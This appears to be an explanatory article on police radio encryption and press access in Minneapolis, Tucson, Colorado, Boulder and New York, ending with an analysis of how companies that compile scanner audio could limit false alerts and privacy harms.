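Minneapolis decided against a delayed audio stream and instead publishes a delayed map of emergency calls without names, addresses or birth dates. Its 911 director, Joni Hodne, told Axios that the city had neither the staff nor the technology to remove private information from the audio, as federal guidelines would require. An agency that already keeps database results off its dispatch channel would have much less to remove.

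Tucson has a similar dashboard, which shows the type, time and general location of each police call from the previous 12 hours and refreshes every 30 minutes. People who want the audio must make a public records request.

A simple program that copied Tucson's page every few hours could turn it into a permanent archive without any AI. The archive would contain no speech recognition errors, because the calls are already text. Because the page gives only general locations, it would be hard to compile a history of one house.

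A reporter would lose a great deal, though, because the page shows neither repeat visits to one address nor what officers said.

### Colorado's law and Boulder's radios

Under Public.Law's text of *C.R.S. Section 24-6-502*, a Colorado police department or sheriff's office that encrypts all of its radio communications must work with Colorado news outlets to create a "communications access policy". The policy must include an agreement that gives the media access to primary dispatch channels through scanners or other feasible technology. It may also require credentials, impose "reasonable restrictions" on the equipment and set a charge for it.

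Lawmakers had considered two bills with stronger rules, but both failed. The Colorado General Assembly's 2018 bill, *HB18-1061*, would have kept dispatch open to everyone and allowed encryption for tactical and investigative traffic. A 2020 bill, *Radio Communications Policies Of Gov Entities*, would have stopped agencies from placing unreasonable and burdensome limits on media access.

The 2021 law has gaps. It applies to an agency that encrypts "all" of its communications, so a department that left one minor channel open could argue that it was exempt. It also requires an agreement but has no provision for what happens if the two sides can't reach one.

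Roberts writes in *A year after the legislature passed a law on police radio encryption* that reporters still could not listen to police radio in Denver or Aurora. A Denver police official replied that the department had tried to resolve the matter with news organisations before the law existed. CFOIC, the open-records coalition that Roberts directs, counted at least 30 Colorado agencies with encrypted dispatch.

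When Boulder encrypted its police radio, it offered to lend three local news outlets a city-owned radio each, worth about $6,000, with the transmitter switched off. Boulder Police said that, unlike most other jurisdictions, the city would not charge for the radios. The outlets would have to agree not to share tactical information or anything that might compromise officers' safety. An outlet that broke the contract could lose its radio, Yellow Scene Magazine reported.

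One of the three, the Daily Camera, declined. Its editor, John Vahlenkamp, said the newspaper doesn't sign agreements to gain access to public safety communications.

His refusal hurts readers, because a newspaper without a radio depends more on the police press office. But the terms are a serious problem, because "tactical" could easily describe an officer's decision to stay out of a dangerous crowd, which was the most important thing reporters found in the Baltimore recordings. If an outlet reported such a decision, the police could take its radio away. A narrower contract could ban publication only while an operation was in progress. That would protect officers during a raid and let reporters describe it the next day.

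### New York encrypts its radio

In July 2023 the New York Police Department (NYPD) began encrypting its radio, starting in northern Brooklyn, as part of a $390 million replacement of its analogue system. "We have to stop giving the bad guys our game plan," the department's technology chief, Ruben Beltran, told a City Council hearing, according to The New York Sun. *Over and out* (Maisel, 2025) reports that in January 2025 the department encrypted much of its citywide Special Operations channel, which had guided reporters to major incidents.

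In early 2023, press groups met police officials and suggested a cheap, internet-based way for journalists to listen to police radio. The NYPD chose not to use it, according to Deadline Club's *Gov. Hochul vetoes bill giving journalists access to police radio transmissions*. According to an article reproduced by the New York State Senate, the NYPD also ruled out live press access that year, saying it no longer vetted journalists or issued their credentials. The mayor's media office now issues the city's press cards.

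On 18 December 2025 the City Council passed a bill to restore some access. The next day, Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a statewide bill that would have given journalists and emergency organisations live access to everything except "sensitive information" (West Side Spirit's *Hochul Vetoes Bill to Keep Police Radios Unencrypted; Press Cries Foul!* (2025) gives the date).

Hochul objected that the bill could expose undercover officers and public officials' movements. She also said agencies would struggle to separate sensitive traffic from the rest, and local governments would have to spend millions of dollars within 90 days. The New York State Broadcasters Association replied in *Gov Hochul Vetoes Police Encryption Bill / NYC Bill Passes City Council* that most police already moved sensitive conversations to mobile phones, and that agencies could charge journalists for the cost of access.

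The bill's wording gives some support to Hochul's complaint that the exemption was too narrow. The bill defined sensitive information as anything that would prejudice a trial, expose a confidential source or investigation, "and" reveal investigative techniques. Read literally, this definition meant police could withhold information only if it would do all three.

Legislators fixed this in a new bill, the New York State Assembly's *Police Radio Transparency Act* (2026). It changes "and" to "or", adds exemptions for undercover work and officials' unpublished movements, leaves out agencies with fewer than 25 officers, and allows 180 days to comply. Both houses had passed it by June 2026, leaving the decision to Hochul, according to the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A11199A* (2026).

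The NYPD warned in June 2025 that live access could threaten victims' privacy, the Associated Press (2025) reported, but neither version lists victims' names, home addresses or medical details as sensitive. As written, the new bill would therefore let police hide a politician's location from reporters but not the location of an overdose patient.

### What became of the city's bill

The city's bill, as Council member Gale Brewer introduced it in November 2025, offered live access to journalists and emergency organisations and delayed access to everyone else (intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1460* (2025)). The Council narrowed the bill before passing it. Mayor Eric Adams left office without acting on it, and his successor, Zohran Mamdani, let it become Local Law 46 of 2026.

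New York City's police encryption law requires police to tell the public and the press about critical incidents in real time over an unencrypted citywide channel, according to the New York State Broadcasters Association's *NYC Police Encryption Legislation Becomes Law* (2026). Police must also give journalists, but not the public, access to encrypted precinct, borough, transit and housing channels, and to any others that don't routinely carry sensitive information. The department may charge journalists for this access, but no more than it costs to provide.

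Under the proposal the NYPD published on 16 July 2026, journalists would hear the encrypted channels over the internet with a one-hour delay. In the broadcasters' summary, "in real time" applies only to the citywide channel, which may explain how the police could propose a delay that defeats much of the purpose of listening. The proposal resembles the internet system that the press groups suggested in 2023, but without the live audio.

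Under the NYPD's *Policy Proposal Pursuant to Local Law 46-2026 Addendum* (2026), journalists may not stream or rebroadcast the audio, share their log-ins, or introduce any software into the platform. The police may audit how people use it, so they could see which precinct a reporter was listening to. The application form asks for the journalist's home address. Anyone who breaks the rules loses access, and rejected applicants have 30 days to appeal by email. The public could comment on the proposal until 13 September.

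The terms would stop an AI company from connecting its software to the platform, but they don't clearly prohibit a journalist from playing the audio aloud and transcribing it with a program on another device. A company with one cooperative press-card holder could perhaps build an archive that way, although the police could revoke that person's access if they interpreted the rules broadly.

### Citizen's two roles

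Citizen had a commercial reason to oppose encryption, because its alerts relied on police radio and its app let users hear the audio. Its chief executive, Andrew Frame, told the Council in 2023 that the NYPD's encryption plan threatened to erase years of progress on public safety. He said the company had sent more than 10 billion notifications and helped save "countless lives", a claim that outsiders can't easily check.

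In July 2025, when most police channels were already encrypted, New York City opened its own account on the Citizen app. The NYC Mayor's Office said the account would send verified alerts to more than 3 million New Yorkers at no cost to the city (*Mayor Adams Expands Public Safety Communications With 'NYC Public Safety' Account*, 2025). The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, objected that apps like Citizen promote racial profiling (S.T.O.P., 2025).

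Citizen could thus benefit from open radio, which would give it material for its own alerts, or from the city account, which would supply official alerts if the radio stayed closed. For the public, the official account is not a full substitute for open radio. It can warn people about a fire, but the city decides what goes into it, so it is unlikely to reveal that police ignored a call.

None of this shows that the partnership influenced the Council, and news organisations with no such arrangement wanted access too. Local Law 46 also gives Citizen less than Frame wanted. The company can use the open citywide channel like anyone else. An employee with a press card could listen to the other channels after a one-hour delay, but putting the audio in the app would break the rules.

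### Who counts as press?

If access is limited to journalists, someone has to decide who qualifies. Colorado leaves much of that decision to trade bodies. Its statute defines media as a news organisation "associated with" a statewide group that represents licensed broadcasters or most of the state's newspapers, according to FindLaw. That definition probably excludes CrimeRadar's owner, but it would also exclude an independent blogger or the 100,000-member Facebook group that followed Tucson's police.

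New York's 2026 bill uses the definition of a journalist in the state's shield law, which protects journalists from having to reveal their sources and covers people who gather or prepare news for a living. The bill also requires applicants to work for an organisation with libel insurance. This requirement is useful because it makes money available to someone like Jeremy Moen, whose encounter with police was allegedly labelled a sex crime by CrimeRadar. But a well-funded AI company could buy a policy more easily than a volunteer who covers one neighbourhood.

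Press cards are becoming more important in New York City because, under the NYPD's plan, anyone who lost a card would also lose access to police radio. In September 2026 the City Council took up a bill to make the cards easier to revoke (Donaldson, 2026, *It could get easier for press passes to get revoked*). The bill was a response to anger at self-described "fangirls" of Luigi Mangione, who was charged with murdering a health insurance executive, after they obtained and showed off official press cards (Hurley, 2026, *Luigi Mangione 'fangirls' could have press passes revoked under new NYC bill*). A cardholder could therefore lose access to police radio because of a dispute about behaviour at a courthouse.

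### Controlling the compilers instead

Agencies could avoid many of these decisions if the companies that compile police radio handled it more carefully. The available controls solve different problems.

Human review mainly prevents false alerts. A reviewer could also hold back an accurate report of an overdose, but only if the company sent medical calls for review and told its staff to suppress them.

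Excluding sensitive talkgroups mainly protects police operations, which is why CrimeRadar removed some of them after the feed providers protested. It also prevents some false alerts, such as the one from Waco's training exercise. It doesn't keep the overdose patient's address private, because that goes out on ordinary dispatch channels.

Short retention periods limit aggregation. If an app deleted each entry after two weeks, the first two calls to the rented house, six months apart, would never appear together. The limit would have to cover the company's own files and any customers' copies as well as what users see. But it would not prevent the harm from a false alert, which occurs within minutes, and it would hinder a reporter looking for slow responses over several years. A platform could instead keep the audio and release only totals.

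Automatic redaction reduces what each accurate alert reveals, but it is easy to do badly. Suppose an app replaces the address of the overdose with a block of 20 homes, each with three residents, but still says that the patient is a 34-year-old man. If half the residents are male and their ages are spread evenly from 0 to 79, there is about a 70 percent chance that he is the only man of that age on the block, so the app would have to remove his age too. A landlord who saw three calls to the block then could not tell which of the 20 homes they concerned.

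Anything left out of the summary also needs to be removed from the audio, or anyone who plays the recording can hear it. Software that searches a transcript for names will miss a name that the speech model transcribed wrongly, even though a person playing the recording might hear it clearly.

Licence terms can require all of these controls, although Broadcastify's terms would not bind a company that uses its own receivers. An agency that encrypted its dispatch channel and licensed an official stream would have more control, because companies would have no other lawful source of live audio.

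That power would be dangerous if the agency could use it against critics. The safest terms would regulate how a company handles every call, for example by setting a deletion date or banning address searches. An auditor can check compliance with those terms without judging whether a story embarrassed the police. Boulder's ban on information that might compromise officers' safety requires that kind of judgement. Who can withdraw access also matters. The NYPD's proposal gives that decision to the police, whereas the 2026 state bill would have the Department of State decide which journalists may listen.
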